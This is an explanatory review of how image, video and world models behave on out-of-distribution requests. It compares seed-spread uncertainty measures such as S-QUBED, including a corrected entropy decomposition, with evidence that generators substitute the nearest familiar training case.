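# Out-of-distribution behaviour and epistemic uncertainty in generative image and video models

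## How image and video generators sample, and what uncertainty means for them

Text-to-image models turn a written description, called a prompt, into a picture, and text-to-video models turn one into a short clip. World models predict the next frames of a video from the frames so far and often an action, such as a key press or a command to a robot arm. All of these models learn from large collections of images or video, and they return something whatever the request. Unlike a search engine, which can return no results, an image generator given a prompt for a person who appears nowhere in its training data still produces a picture of somebody.

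Researchers call a request out-of-distribution (OOD) when the training data did not contain it or hardly covered it. Some think a generator's outputs for such a request vary from attempt to attempt, while others think it keeps returning the same familiar but wrong answer. Anyone who wants to detect missing knowledge has to take a position on this, and understanding the positions requires knowing how these models produce an output.

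### From noise to picture

Most current image and video generators are diffusion models or closely related flow-matching models. Some systems combine diffusion with the next-token prediction used in language models, as *Lens* (2026) recounts. During training, developers add some amount of random noise to an image and train a neural network, the denoiser, to recover the original from the noisy version and the caption. This is easy when there is little noise, but with a lot of noise, many different originals could have produced the same noisy image. Because training penalises squared error, the ideal denoiser outputs the mean of all the clean images compatible with the noisy one, a standard result given in *Guidance as Variance Matching* (Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues, 2026).

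Generation runs the process in reverse. The sampler starts with a canvas of pure noise and applies the denoiser, which returns something close to a blur. The sampler then moves the canvas part of the way towards that blur and applies the denoiser again. In DDIM, a widely used sampler, the noise levels determine the size of the move. To go from level 10 to level 8, for example, DDIM adds 0.8 times the current canvas to 0.2 times the predicted clean picture. As the noise falls, fewer originals remain compatible with the canvas, so the denoiser's average of them becomes sharper. Layout settles earlier than texture. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the procedure as gradually refining coarse structure into fine detail.

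The seed determines the random noise that sampling starts from. The DDIM sampler is deterministic after that, so the same model, prompt and seed give the same picture again. The DDPM sampler adds fresh noise at every step, which the seed also determines. Seed spread is how much one model's pictures for the same prompt differ when only the seed changes. Training aims for some spread. Training images captioned "a cat" show many different cats, so a model that had learned the data perfectly would also generate many different cats.

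Guidance narrows this variety. In its usual form the denoiser makes two predictions at each step, with the prompt and without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

Setting w to 1 gives the ordinary prompted prediction. Users of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open image model, typically set it to 7.5. If the denoiser predicts a brightness of 0.50 for a pixel without the prompt and 0.52 with it, a scale of 7.5 pushes the value to 0.65. Guidance makes pictures look better, but not by making the predictions more accurate. When Backour and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at its published scale of 4.5, the denoising error was higher than without guidance at every sampling step, by up to a factor of four. Their explanation is that guidance restores variation that averaging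 removes from the predictions. They also note that guidance is known to make the finished outputs less diverse. Changing the guidance scale can therefore change the measured seed spread without changing what the model has learned.

Most of these models run diffusion in a compressed space rather than on pixels. An encoder compresses the image or clip into a smaller grid of numbers, and a decoder turns the diffusion result back into pixels. When the prompt is only text, the encoder is needed in training but not in generation. *RGBX-Next* (2026) gives the common compression ratio for video as eight in each spatial direction and four in time. Wan 2.1, a video model with public weights, uses those ratios and stores 16 numbers at each compressed position, according to *Generative Cinematographer* (2026). An 81-frame clip becomes 21 compressed frames, which hold about 46 times fewer numbers than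 the original.

World models also take an action as input. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes one trained on simulated control tasks. An encoder compresses the observed frame into a code, a dynamics model uses that code and the chosen action to generate the next code in as few as four denoising steps, and a decoder renders the frame. Each predicted code becomes input for the next, so an early mistake carries through the rest of the predicted sequence, called a rollout. All three components are learned networks, so a gap in the training data can cause errors in any of them.

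### Requests outside the data

"Out of distribution" covers situations that have rather little in common:

- The concept may be absent. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, trained a text-to-image model on photographs alone, so that a prompt for an oil painting asks for something they had deliberately left out.
- It may be present but rare. In the training set that Hansen and Wang built from 200 simulated tasks, frame counts are very uneven: the 20 largest tasks supply 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest supply 0.7%.
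- Every part may be familiar while the combination is new, as with two objects that each appeared in training clips but never in the same scene. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, used a two-dimensional simulator of moving objects and tested combinations as a category of their own.
- A physical value may lie beyond the trained range. The same kind of simulator can launch a ball faster than any ball in the training clips.
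- A simulated world may be in a state that the training data never visited, such as a maze with an unseen layout. No odd prompt is needed here. A user can steer into the gap with perfectly ordinary actions.

Coverage means how well the training data fills the range of concepts, states and actions on which people use the model. Researchers can measure it in a simulator by counting, but they mostly cannot measure it for a commercial product. This is a weakness in the literature, because the claim that a model had never seen something is often a guess.

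Outsiders have little information about these models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average had dropped from 58 to about 40 in a year, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Midjourney and xAI scored lowest, with 14 points each. Midjourney's score is the relevant one for image generation because the product assessed was its image generator V7 (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

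Public weights do not show what a model was trained on either. *Rethinking Video Autoencoders for Interactive World Models* (2026) notes that the encoder-decoder pairs of text-to-video generators are released with weights but without training data or code. European law now requires a public summary of training content, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must name the large public datasets and the top 10% of scraped web domains. A list of domains can make it likely that a model trained on pictures of some obscure animal, but it can hardly rule that out.

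Even full access to the training images can leave doubt about what a model has learned from. Ren and colleagues had access to every image and filtered them twice, by caption and then by visual similarity to art-related terms. When they inspected 10,000 of the remaining images by eye, they still found about 70 with some kind of artwork, including sculptures and logos. At that rate, the full set of 9.11 million would contain around 65,000. They also replaced the usual text encoder, CLIP, because it was itself trained on images and could have introduced visual knowledge of art through the prompt, which searching the image collection alone would not have revealed.

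Some studies therefore define "out-of-distribution" by the request rather than by the training data. In *Dreaming in Distribution*, Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) gave video models the openings of 1,487 real clips in which something is about to go wrong, such as a running child who has begun to stumble. They say they use "out-of-distribution" as an operational label for departures from everyday routine, because nobody outside the developers can check the training data. This is sensible, but videos of people falling are common online, and a large video model has probably trained on many of them. Failures on these clips are therefore evidence about how models handle unusual events, but much less clearly about how they handle events missing from the training data.

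### Three kinds of inconsistency

People call a generator inconsistent for different reasons, which are easiest to tell apart by looking at what changes between the things being compared.

Seed spread is how much a model's outputs vary when the prompt stays the same and only the seed changes. Measuring it takes little compute and is possible with any product that accepts repeated requests. The simplest version generates two images from one prompt and scores how alike they are. *Towards Understanding and Quantifying Uncertainty for Text-to-Image Generation* (Franchi, Nguyen Trong and colleagues, 2024) tested this as a baseline.

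Giving two separately trained models the same prompt and starting noise measures how much the models disagree. If the noise differed, the comparison would also include the ordinary variation between seeds. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, using denoisers trained on separate halves of a dataset. Most researchers can't afford to train a second large generator, so some work with several plausible versions of a single model.

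Inconsistency between frames is visible in a single clip, as when one face drifts into another or the background rearranges itself. When Peddi and colleagues had open video models extend clips in several chunks, they saw erratic motion and gradual drift in the identity of people and places, partly because early frames had dropped out of the window of frames the model could still use. This memory limit can spoil even a clip of a familiar subject. A consistent clip can still show the wrong event throughout.

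### Vague prompts and unfamiliar ones

Statisticians divide uncertainty by whether more knowledge would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even with full knowledge, because the prompt is vague or the event is random. *How Confident are Video Models?* (Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar, 2025) gives the example prompt "a cat doing something". The cat might be eating, jumping or meowing beside a door, and more footage of cats would not reveal which the user meant. For a world model, an equivalent example is how a die will land.

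Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and suitable data could reduce it. Franchi and colleagues give the example of a prompt for Kishida Fumio, then prime minister of Japan. The prompt is clear, since only one man fits it, but a model trained only on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures of animals and everyday objects, has no basis for drawing his face. Training on a few hundred captioned photographs of him would presumably help.

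The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less sharp than the two prompts suggest. Franchi and colleagues illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with the typo "fis", which might produce a fish or a fist. But a model trained on enough misspelt captions could learn that people who type "fis" nearly always mean "fish", in which case much of the uncertainty was epistemic. Franchi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still disagree about how to define epistemic uncertainty, and they use an informal definition based on the model's knowledge.

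Measuring either kind of uncertainty usually takes two tools. One is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. Entropy is zero if every seed gives the same animal, one bit if the seeds split evenly between two animals, and two bits if they split evenly among four. Deciding when two pictures count as the same outcome is difficult. No two seeds produce identical pixels, and pixel distance tracks meaning badly. Franchi and colleagues observe that swapping the black and white stripes of a zebra changes an enormous number of pixels, though the picture still shows a zebra.

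Researchers therefore use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate network computes from an image, a clip or a text so that similar contents lie close together. Two zebras with opposite stripes should land near each other, and a horse somewhat further away. Mei and colleagues embed each generated clip and estimate the entropy of the points, using a continuous version of the formula. Any such estimate depends on the embedding network as well as the generator. If that network places two different politicians in dark suits at nearly the same point, a generator that switches between them will appear consistent.

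If one prompt run with ten seeds produces ten very different clips, the prompt may be vague or the model may lack the concept. Mei and colleagues expect this variation when a model trained only on cats and dogs has to show a lion. If the ten clips are similar, the model may have learned the subject well, or it may have replaced the requested subject with the same familiar one each time. Researchers disagree about what one can infer about a model's missing knowledge from its outputs alone. Some think the variation among the clips is informative once the vagueness of the prompt has been accounted for. Others hold that identifying missing knowledge requires a second model or a comparison with what the output should have shown.

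## The view that varied outputs reveal missing knowledge

Mei and colleagues argue that variation across seeds can reveal missing knowledge, using the example of an imagined video model trained only on clips of cats and dogs. A user asks it for "a lion roaring in the wild". One run might produce a large cat meowing in a leafy park, and the next a cat that barks in a forest. The prompt is clear, so vagueness can't explain why the clips differ. Training the model on footage of lions should remove this variation, which would make the uncertainty epistemic.

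This view is plausible because of how these models sample. If a model has learned what the prompt means, many different starting noises should lead to the same kind of content. If it hasn't, the prompt constrains the output less, and the noise has more influence on the content, such as which partly suitable animal appears.

This view has some precedent in language models. Semantic entropy is computed by asking a model the same question several times, grouping the answers by meaning and taking the entropy across the groups. High entropy predicts wrong answers fairly well. *Directional Concentration Uncertainty* (Chattopadhyay, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) measures how widely the answers' embeddings scatter instead of grouping the answers, and it flagged wrong answers about as well as semantic entropy or better.

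The view has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, large spread means that the model lacks knowledge of its subject, and similar clips mean that it has that knowledge. In the weak version, large spread on a clear prompt is a sign of missing knowledge, but a model can also lack knowledge and still produce similar clips. Mei and colleagues open with a model that shows Albert Einstein when asked for "Jeff Einstein", an example that fits the weak version better. Their method depends on the strong version, because it treats low spread as confidence.

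### How S-QUBED turns clips into a number

Mei and colleagues call their method S-QUBED, for Semantically-Quantifying Uncertainty with Bayesian Entropy Decomposition. It tries to separate the variety that comes from a vague prompt from the variety that comes from the model:

1. A language model writes ten more specific versions of the user's prompt. "A cat doing something" might become "a cat licking its paws before turning to the camera and meowing".
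2. A text-embedding network embeds the ten refined prompts. A standard compression technique, principal component analysis, shortens the embeddings.
3. S-QUBED fits a probability distribution to these ten points and computes its entropy. This is the aleatoric part.
4. The video model makes ten clips for each refined prompt, 100 in all, and a video-embedding network embeds each clip.
5. S-QUBED fits a separate distribution to each group of ten clips, computes the entropy of each and averages the ten results. This is the epistemic part.
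6. The total uncertainty is the sum of the two parts.

In symbols, ℓ is the user's prompt, Z the refined prompt and V the clip. The method treats generation as a two-stage process, in which the clip's distribution is an average over refined prompts:

p(V | ℓ) = ∫ p(V | z) p(z | ℓ) dz

This resembles existing practice, because many video products already have a language model expand the user's prompt before generation. The aleatoric part is h(Z | ℓ), the entropy of the refined prompts. The epistemic part is h(V | Z), the average entropy of the clips once the refined prompt is fixed.

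The distribution in steps 3 and 5 is the von Mises-Fisher distribution. It treats each embedding as an arrow of length one, so that all the tips lie on a sphere, and it plays the role on that sphere that the bell curve plays on a line. The density at an arrow x is

f(x) = Cₙ(κ) · exp(κ μᵀx)

Here μ is the mean direction, and μᵀx is the cosine of the angle between x and that mean. The concentration parameter κ (kappa) controls how quickly the density falls away from the mean. At κ = 0 every direction is equally likely, and a large κ describes a narrow bundle of arrows. The factor Cₙ(κ) makes the probabilities add up to one in n dimensions:

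Cₙ(κ) = κ^(n/2−1) / ((2π)^(n/2) · I_(n/2−1)(κ))

where I is a standard function, the modified Bessel function of the first kind.

To fit κ, one averages the ten arrows and measures the length R of the result. Identical arrows give R = 1, while arrows that point in all directions mostly cancel. The best-fitting κ solves Aₙ(κ) = R, where Aₙ(κ) is the ratio I_(n/2)(κ) / I_(n/2−1)(κ). The entropy follows directly:

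h = −log Cₙ(κ) − κ Aₙ(κ)

In three dimensions, if the average arrow has length R = 0.9, κ is about 10 and the entropy is about 0.54 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits). At R = 0.5, κ drops to about 1.8 and the entropy rises to 2.12. The entropy reaches its maximum of 2.53 when all directions are equally likely. For a very tight bundle with R = 0.99, it is −1.77. Negative values are normal for continuous distributions, but they mean that the entropy can't be read as a number of possible outcomes. It is useful only for comparing one prompt with another.

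The fit has two weaknesses in the lion example. The distribution has a single peak, so if five clips show cats and five show dogs, the result is one broad cloud centred between the two groups. Ten clips is also a small sample. In a space with many dimensions, the average of ten unit-length arrows pointing in random directions still has a length of about 0.32, so the fitted κ will usually overstate how well the clips agree.

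Adding the two parts brings in another arbitrary choice, the number of dimensions n kept after compression. For tight clusters, halving κ raises the entropy by about 0.35 × (n − 1) nats, which is 0.7 in three dimensions and 6.6 in twenty. The choice of n therefore affects how heavily the prompt's vagueness counts in the total.

### Tests on Cosmos-Predict2

Mei and colleagues tested the method on Cosmos-Predict2, a video model from Nvidia with public weights. They had considered Google's Veo 3, but they could generate only 5 to 20 videos a month with it, and S-QUBED needs 100 for a single prompt. They took their prompts from two large collections of captioned video, Panda-70M and VidGen-1M. They appear to have sampled about 200 from each, spread evenly over animals, food, games, people and other subjects. Their wording could also mean 200 per subject, but their dataset has roughly 40,000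 clips, which fits 200 prompts from each collection at 100 clips per prompt.

A test of calibration also needs a measure of accuracy. Each caption belongs to a real clip, so Mei and colleagues scored the generated clips by their similarity to the real one. To choose between four similarity measures, they ranked ten Panda-70M prompts by how vague they seemed and checked which measure fell as vagueness rose. The CLIP score, which compares embeddings, fell with a p-value of 0.009. The other three measures, which compare pixels and visual features more directly, had p-values from 0.381 to 1.000.

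They judged this, and all the later results, with Kendall's τ, which is −1 if the prompt with higher uncertainty has lower accuracy in every pair of prompts, and 0 if this is true of half the pairs. With ten prompts and no ties, a p-value of 0.009 corresponds to a τ of about −0.64, or 37 of the 45 pairs in the expected order.

In the main tests all the correlations with the CLIP score were negative, as the method predicts, at these confidence levels:

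| Estimate | Panda-70M | VidGen-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 99% | 89.9% |
| Aleatoric part | 94.5% | 92.3% |
| Epistemic part | 98.3% | 91.7% |

Only the results for the total and the epistemic part on Panda-70M are statistically significant at the usual 95% level, although Mei and colleagues also describe the results for the two parts on VidGen-1M as significant. They had expected vagueness to vary less in VidGen-1M because its captions are more detailed.

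A confidence level also doesn't measure how strong a correlation is. The p-value for total uncertainty on Panda-70M was 0.001, which for 200 prompts corresponds to a τ of about −0.16. In a pair of prompts, the more uncertain one would then have the less accurate clips about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The same calculation gives about 54% for VidGen-1M, so uncertainty is a fairly weak guide to whether the clips for an individual prompt are accurate. If the samples were larger than 200, the correlations were weaker still.

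Part of the correlation may also come from how the test measures accuracy, which is the average similarity of all the clips generated for a prompt to one real clip. If the generated clips vary widely for any reason, some must be far from the real one, and this lowers the average. When spread and accuracy are measured in the same embedding space, the average similarity equals R, the length of the mean of the clips' unit embeddings, times the cosine of the angle between that mean and the real clip's embedding. Clips with R = 0.5 therefore can't average above 0.5. S-QUBED measures spread and accuracy with different embedding networks, which weakens this link but doesn't remove it. For example, one Panda-70M prompt was "A display of pictures and information about a school." A model with perfect knowledge of schools would still score badly on it, because the caption doesn't specify which display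 the real clip showed.

The accuracy measure adds to the problem. Mei and colleagues chose the CLIP score because it fell with vagueness, then used it to check a total uncertainty estimate that includes vagueness. The epistemic result is less affected because they computed it only on prompts with the lowest aleatoric estimates. But those estimates came from the method itself, so any vagueness the language model failed to detect would have remained in those prompts.

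None of the tests reproduces the lion example. Doing so would require a model with a known gap in its training data, and ideally the same model after training had filled the gap. The closest case is a prompt for the logo of "Behind the Gloves", for which the epistemic estimate was high and the clips were inaccurate. Mei and colleagues conclude that the model lacks knowledge of the logo. They may well be right, but they didn't check the training data.

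### An error in the total

S-QUBED adds its two parts on the strength of this equation:

h(V | ℓ) = h(V | Z) + h(Z | ℓ)

Mei and colleagues call this a standard decomposition and give a proof in their appendix, but the equation is wrong. The left-hand side is the entropy of the clip. To compute it, one needs the logarithm of the clip's overall probability, which sums over every refined prompt that could have led to it. The second line of the proof uses the logarithm of p(v | z) p(z | ℓ) instead, which is the probability of the clip together with one particular refined prompt. From there the proof arrives at the joint entropy of clip and refined prompt. The right-hand side does equal that joint entropy, by the textbook definition of conditional entropy that *The Information Complexity of Decision Trees* (2026) also uses. The correct identity for the clip alone is

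h(V | ℓ) = h(V | Z) + I(V; Z | ℓ)

The last term, the mutual information, is how much one learns about the refined prompt by watching the clip.

Suppose the language model turns "a cat jumping" into "a cat jumping on a Tuesday" or "a cat jumping on a Friday" with equal probability. The video model ignores the day and shows a black cat half the time and a white cat the other half. The two clips are equally likely, so the output entropy is 1 bit. S-QUBED's equation gives 2 bits, because it adds 1 bit for the choice of day to 1 bit for the colour of the cat. The correct identity replaces the bit for the day with the mutual information between the clip and the day. This is zero because the clip does not depend on the day, so the total is 1 bit.

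The equation gives the right answer in a case like this only if each clip reveals which refined prompt produced it, for example if Tuesday always meant a black cat and Friday a white one. Otherwise it overstates the total by the uncertainty that remains about the refined prompt after one has watched the clip. An example from Mei and colleagues suggests that this can be substantial. For "The characters from ni no kuni", a video game, the refined prompts include "Describe the main cast from Ni no Kuni" and "Create a character sheet for a Ni no Kuni party member". Their wording differs a good deal, and they read more like writing assignments than descriptions of a scene, so a video model might well produce much the same characters for both.

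Mei and colleagues posted the paper on 2 October 2025 and had not revised it or its proof as of February 2026. The same group's next method, in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025), instead trains a probe to estimate the video model's confidence.

The error does not affect the epistemic part, h(V | Z), because that term appears in both equations and S-QUBED computes it separately. Its correlations with accuracy therefore don't depend on the total. The total is a joint entropy, which differs from the quantity Mei and colleagues define, but it can still be useful if it is labelled as one. *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies a related method to database queries written by language models, explicitly defines total uncertainty as a joint entropy and reports the entropy of the outputs separately.

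Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) had already published the correct split for language models in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. They generated clarifications of a question such as "Who is the president of this country?", collected the model's answers to each, and divided the output entropy into mutual information and the average entropy that remained. Their aleatoric term is the mutual information, so clarifications that don't change the answer add nothing to it, whereas S-QUBED would count them.

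### What clarification leaves behind

Correcting the total doesn't show whether h(V | Z) measures missing knowledge. Hou and colleagues treat the entropy left after clarification as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty only on the assumption that ambiguous input is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty, and they acknowledge that this departs from the usual definition.

Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, explain what goes wrong when the assumption fails by applying the identity to a perfect model, one that knows the true probability of every outcome for every possible user intention. Its epistemic uncertainty is zero, but the entropy left after clarification is above zero whenever the outcome is random given the intention. If the prompt asks for a fair die coming to rest, a perfect video model shows all six faces equally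 often, so log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits of entropy remain. Someone who mistook this entropy for missing knowledge would look for more footage of dice, which would not reduce it.

Prompts for image and video models normally allow many correct outputs. "A tabby cat napping on a couch" is quite specific, but it leaves open the couch, the light, the camera angle and the cat's markings, and a good model should vary all of them. The same is true of the lion prompt. Training on lions would stop the model from generating barking cats, but it would also teach the model about males with manes, lionesses, cubs, savannah and night-time footage. The clips would then vary less in species and perhaps more in everything else. Whether the entropy of their embeddings falls depends on which change affects the embeddings more, and Mei and colleagues give no reason to expect that the change in species always has the larger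 effect.

Vashurin and colleagues also report results that favour using spread as a practical signal. They gave clear questions to groups of language models and tested how well different scores picked out the wrong answers. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one; guessing gives 0.5. The spread left after clarification, averaged over the models, had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.81 across six combinations of models and question sets. Disagreement between the models, their estimate of epistemic uncertainty, reached only 0.54 to 0.68.

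So leftover spread can be a good error detector even if "epistemic" is the wrong name for it. But these were factual questions with short answers, where a model that has learned the answer should vary little. Vashurin and colleagues make the same point about the theory, that the epistemic reading holds when the user's intention fully determines the outcome. Some image prompts come close to this. For example, a portrait of a named politician should always show the same face, whatever the background. Measuring the spread across seeds only on the face would give a better guide to the model's ignorance.

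### Counting distinct outputs

One way to disregard harmless variation is to label each output by the feature that matters and compute the entropy of the labels. Suppose ten seeds for the lion prompt give five cats, three dogs and two lions. The entropy is

−(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 1.49 bits

Raising 2 to this power gives 2.8, which can be read as an effective number of animals, meaning that the outputs are about as varied as if 2.8 animals had been equally common. Differences in background and camera angle no longer affect the result. The label entropy is also easier to interpret than a von Mises-Fisher entropy, because it can't be negative and ten identical labels always give zero. But ten cats give zero just as ten lions do, so the entropy has to be paired with a check of whether the label is right. Someone must also choose the labels in advance, and a classifier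 without a category for lions would produce a misleading count.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, avoid labels by working from similarities. Their score takes n outputs and a function that rates each pair from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. The ratings form an n × n table, K. Dividing it by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ (numbers that describe how the similarities group together) are never negative and add up to one, so that one can treat them as probabilities. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

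Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Suppose four clips form two pairs, where the clips within each pair are identical and the two pairs have nothing in common. The eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the entropy is log 2 and the score is 2. Four identical clips score 1, and four completely different ones score 4. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a comparison of diversity measures, groups this score with others that can be read as an effective number of distinct items.

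If different animals count as completely different, the five cats, three dogs and two lions score 2.8, the same as before. The Vendi score has the advantage of accounting for partial resemblance. If the similarity function rates a cat and a lion at 0.6, the score falls to about 2.5, since swapping one for the other now counts as a smaller change. Whether this is desirable depends on the purpose. It is unhelpful for finding out whether the model can draw a lion, because it gives less weight to the confusion between lions and cats that the user needs to detect.

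The average difference between pairs of outputs is a simpler measure than the Vendi score, but it levels off as variety grows. For two, four and eight equally common and completely different kinds of output, it gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, while the Vendi score gives 2, 4 and 8. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of scores that give different weight to rare outputs. For nine identical cats and one unrelated animal, the original score is 1.38, while the version that uses only the largest eigenvalue gives 1.11. The choice of version matters when a model makes the same mistake on nearly every seed and is right on only a few.

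All these scores describe a set of outputs without comparing it with anything, and Friedman and Dieng advise using theirs alongside a measure of quality. The scores also don't separate variety caused by a vague prompt from variety caused by the model's missing knowledge, unless they are adapted to do so. The logarithm of the Vendi score is the von Neumann entropy, which *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) uses in the correct form of the split, with clarified prompts as in Hou and colleagues' method. For image generators, *Conditional Vendi Score* (2024) separates the variety that prompts introduce from the variety that the model adds. One of its tests used pictures of ten types of animal from Stable Diffusion XL, an image model with public weights. The researchers simulated generators with a known amount of variety by choosing pictures of between one and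 ten types, and the conditional score followed the same pattern as a reference measure based on clusters.

### Recent measurements on pictures and clips

Embedding distances can also be large when images differ in style but not in content. *ACVA-Bench* (2026), which tests how text-to-image models depict abstract concepts, measures the two separately. A vision-language model describes the central visual metaphor of each picture. The benchmark then clusters the embedded descriptions and computes the entropy of the clusters, along with the average distance between the pictures themselves. Ten pictures of freedom might show ten birds in different styles and colours. Their image distance would be high and their metaphor entropy low, which *ACVA-Bench* calls "pseudo-diversity". A generator that always painted the same wrong animal against a new background would show the same pattern, and it would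 count as varied if only image distance were measured.

*ACVA-Bench* computes its main diversity figures only from pictures that pass a validity check, so they measure variety among acceptable depictions. This is sensible for judging creativity, but someone looking for missing knowledge would also want the rejected pictures, which the benchmark includes in its unfiltered results.

In *Toward Uncertainty Quantification in Modern Art*, Roy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) wrote captions for 250 modern artworks and had Wan 2.1 generate four videos from each caption alone, using a different seed for each. They computed several measures of spread, including one based on κ, and found that most of them carried nearly the same information. A vision-language model separately described the subject, setting, action and style of each clip. The κ-based measure had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the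 disagreement between these descriptions, so spread in the embeddings does reflect differences that can be put into words. The rankings of the artworks by spread also depended on the embedding network, with an average correlation of 0.80 between networks and 0.70 for the least similar pair.

A single number doesn't show how the outputs differ. Four clips might be spread out because three agree and one is odd, because they form two pairs, or because all four differ. When Roy and colleagues built sets with known patterns of disagreement, the κ-based measure identified the sets with one odd clip at an AUROC of 0.35, worse than guessing, while a measure designed for the purpose reached 1.00. Two equal pairs were still hard to recognise from four seeds with either kind of measure. For the lion prompt, a model that usually generates one of two animals could therefore look much like one with no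 consistent output.

Roy and colleagues also compared the clips with the artworks behind the captions. Mei and colleagues' results suggest that spread should be greater when the clips miss their target, but high spread was about equally common either way. It occurred in 97 of the 157 cases (62%) where at least one of the four clips came fairly close to the original artwork, and in 56 of the other 93 (60%). This isn't a clean test for missing knowledge, because a caption for a surrealist painting permits many good clips that look nothing like the painting, and Roy and colleagues didn't clarify the captions first, as S-QUBED would. But Mei and colleagues measured accuracy in much the same way, by similarity to an original that the model never received.

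## The view that models substitute the nearest familiar case

A video model returned a clip of Albert Einstein for "Jeff Einstein", but this is a single example, and Mei and colleagues don't say how many other seeds gave the same face. If most did, the clips would closely resemble one another, and S-QUBED would probably not detect the problem.

Substitution means showing a familiar thing or event in place of the one requested. If generators make much the same substitution every time, seed spread is a poor guide to their errors, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose the correct output is a number, such as the speed of a ball. Over many seeds,

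mean squared error = (average output − correct value)² + variance of the outputs

Comparing seeds reveals only the part of the error that is variance. If the correct speed is 2.5 and every seed gives 3.75, the squared error is 1.56 and the variance is zero. If half the seeds give 3.75 and the other half 1.25, the squared error is still 1.56, but all of it is variance. The dispute is largely about which of these patterns is more common.

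### Balls beyond the trained range

The main evidence for substitution comes from Kang and colleagues, who generated all their training clips in a two-dimensional simulator and so knew exactly what the clips left out. Each clip shows a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding head-on without losing energy, or a ball falling under gravity with some initial sideways speed. They trained video diffusion models on these clips from scratch, except for the encoder and decoder, which were pretrained on ordinary images and video. Each model receives the first three of 32 frames, enough to work out how fast the balls are moving, and generates the rest. Only one continuation is correct, so errors can't be explained by a vague request or by chance.

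The datasets had 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million clips, and the models had between 22.5 million and 310 million parameters. To score a generated clip, Kang and colleagues located the balls by colour, calculated their velocities and averaged the differences from the simulator's values. The simulator's own clips of constant motion score 0.010 rather than zero, because measuring velocity from pixels is inexact.

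Within the trained range, the error for constant motion fell from 0.022 with the smallest model and dataset to 0.012 with the largest, which is about as low as the measure allows. Outside the trained range of speeds and sizes, the largest model's error was 0.427, about 36 times higher, and scaling had no consistent effect. As the data grew from 30,000 clips to 300,000 and then 3 million, the error of an 89.5-million-parameter model went from 0.433 to 0.328 and back up to 0.358. A model with 456 million parameters did no better. But the larger datasets only added clips from the same range, so the result doesn't rule out that more varied data would help.

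The models did much better on new combinations of familiar objects. To test these, Kang and colleagues used PHYRE, a simulator in which objects such as balls, bars and jars fall and hit one another. Each scene contains a red ball and four of eight other types of object, which gives 70 possible sets. They trained the 456-million-parameter model on 6, 30 or 60 of these sets and tested it on ten others. People judged 67% of the resulting clips physically implausible after training on 6 sets, 18% after 30 and 10% after 60. For sets the model had trained on, the rate was 2% to 3%. The smaller 89.5-million-parameter model did worse, with 24% of its clips judged implausible after training on 60 sets.

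Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the variety of combinations, not just the volume of data. That seems plausible, but each set contributed 100,000 clips, so variety and volume rose together in this experiment.

### Which examples the models imitate

Many kinds of mistake could produce a large error outside the training range. Kang and colleagues claim more specifically that the models generalise in a "case-based" way, imitating the closest training example instead of applying a rule.

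They first trained models on clips with a gap in the middle of the speed range. One model saw only speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0. When the opening frames showed a ball moving at a speed in between, the ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the trained bands instead of keeping a constant speed. The errors mostly disappeared when the gap was narrower. Including some clips from the middle also helped, with the total number of clips unchanged. For collisions, where two speeds can vary, the models did well on missing combinations in the region surrounded by trained ones and badly on those outside that region.

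In another test, models trained only on balls moving at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0 had to continue clips of slower balls. A model that had only seen balls moving from left to right made the slow balls too fast. When Kang and colleagues added mirror images of the clips to the training data, some slow balls reversed direction after the opening frames. They attribute the reversals to the model treating a reversed clip as the closest match.

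A ball moving right at 1.0 differs in velocity by 1.5 from the slowest rightward training clip and by 3.5 from the slowest leftward one, so velocity alone doesn't explain why the model would substitute a leftward clip. The nearest-case explanation works only if the network compares clips in some other way, perhaps by the ball's position in the opening frames, where a slow ball barely moves in either direction. "Nearest" therefore depends on how the network represents a clip, which makes the substitute hard to predict from a list of the training data.

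Kang and colleagues investigated this similarity by making pairs of attributes conflict. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then gave it opening frames with a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 tests, the blue ball turned into a square immediately after the opening frames, and the red square turned into a ball. The model matched the frames to training clips by colour and changed the shape to fit. Colour also took priority over size in all 202 tests of that pair. Across all the pairs, colour ranked first, followed by size, velocity and shape. Kang and colleagues suggest this may be why video generators so often fail to preserve an object's shape.

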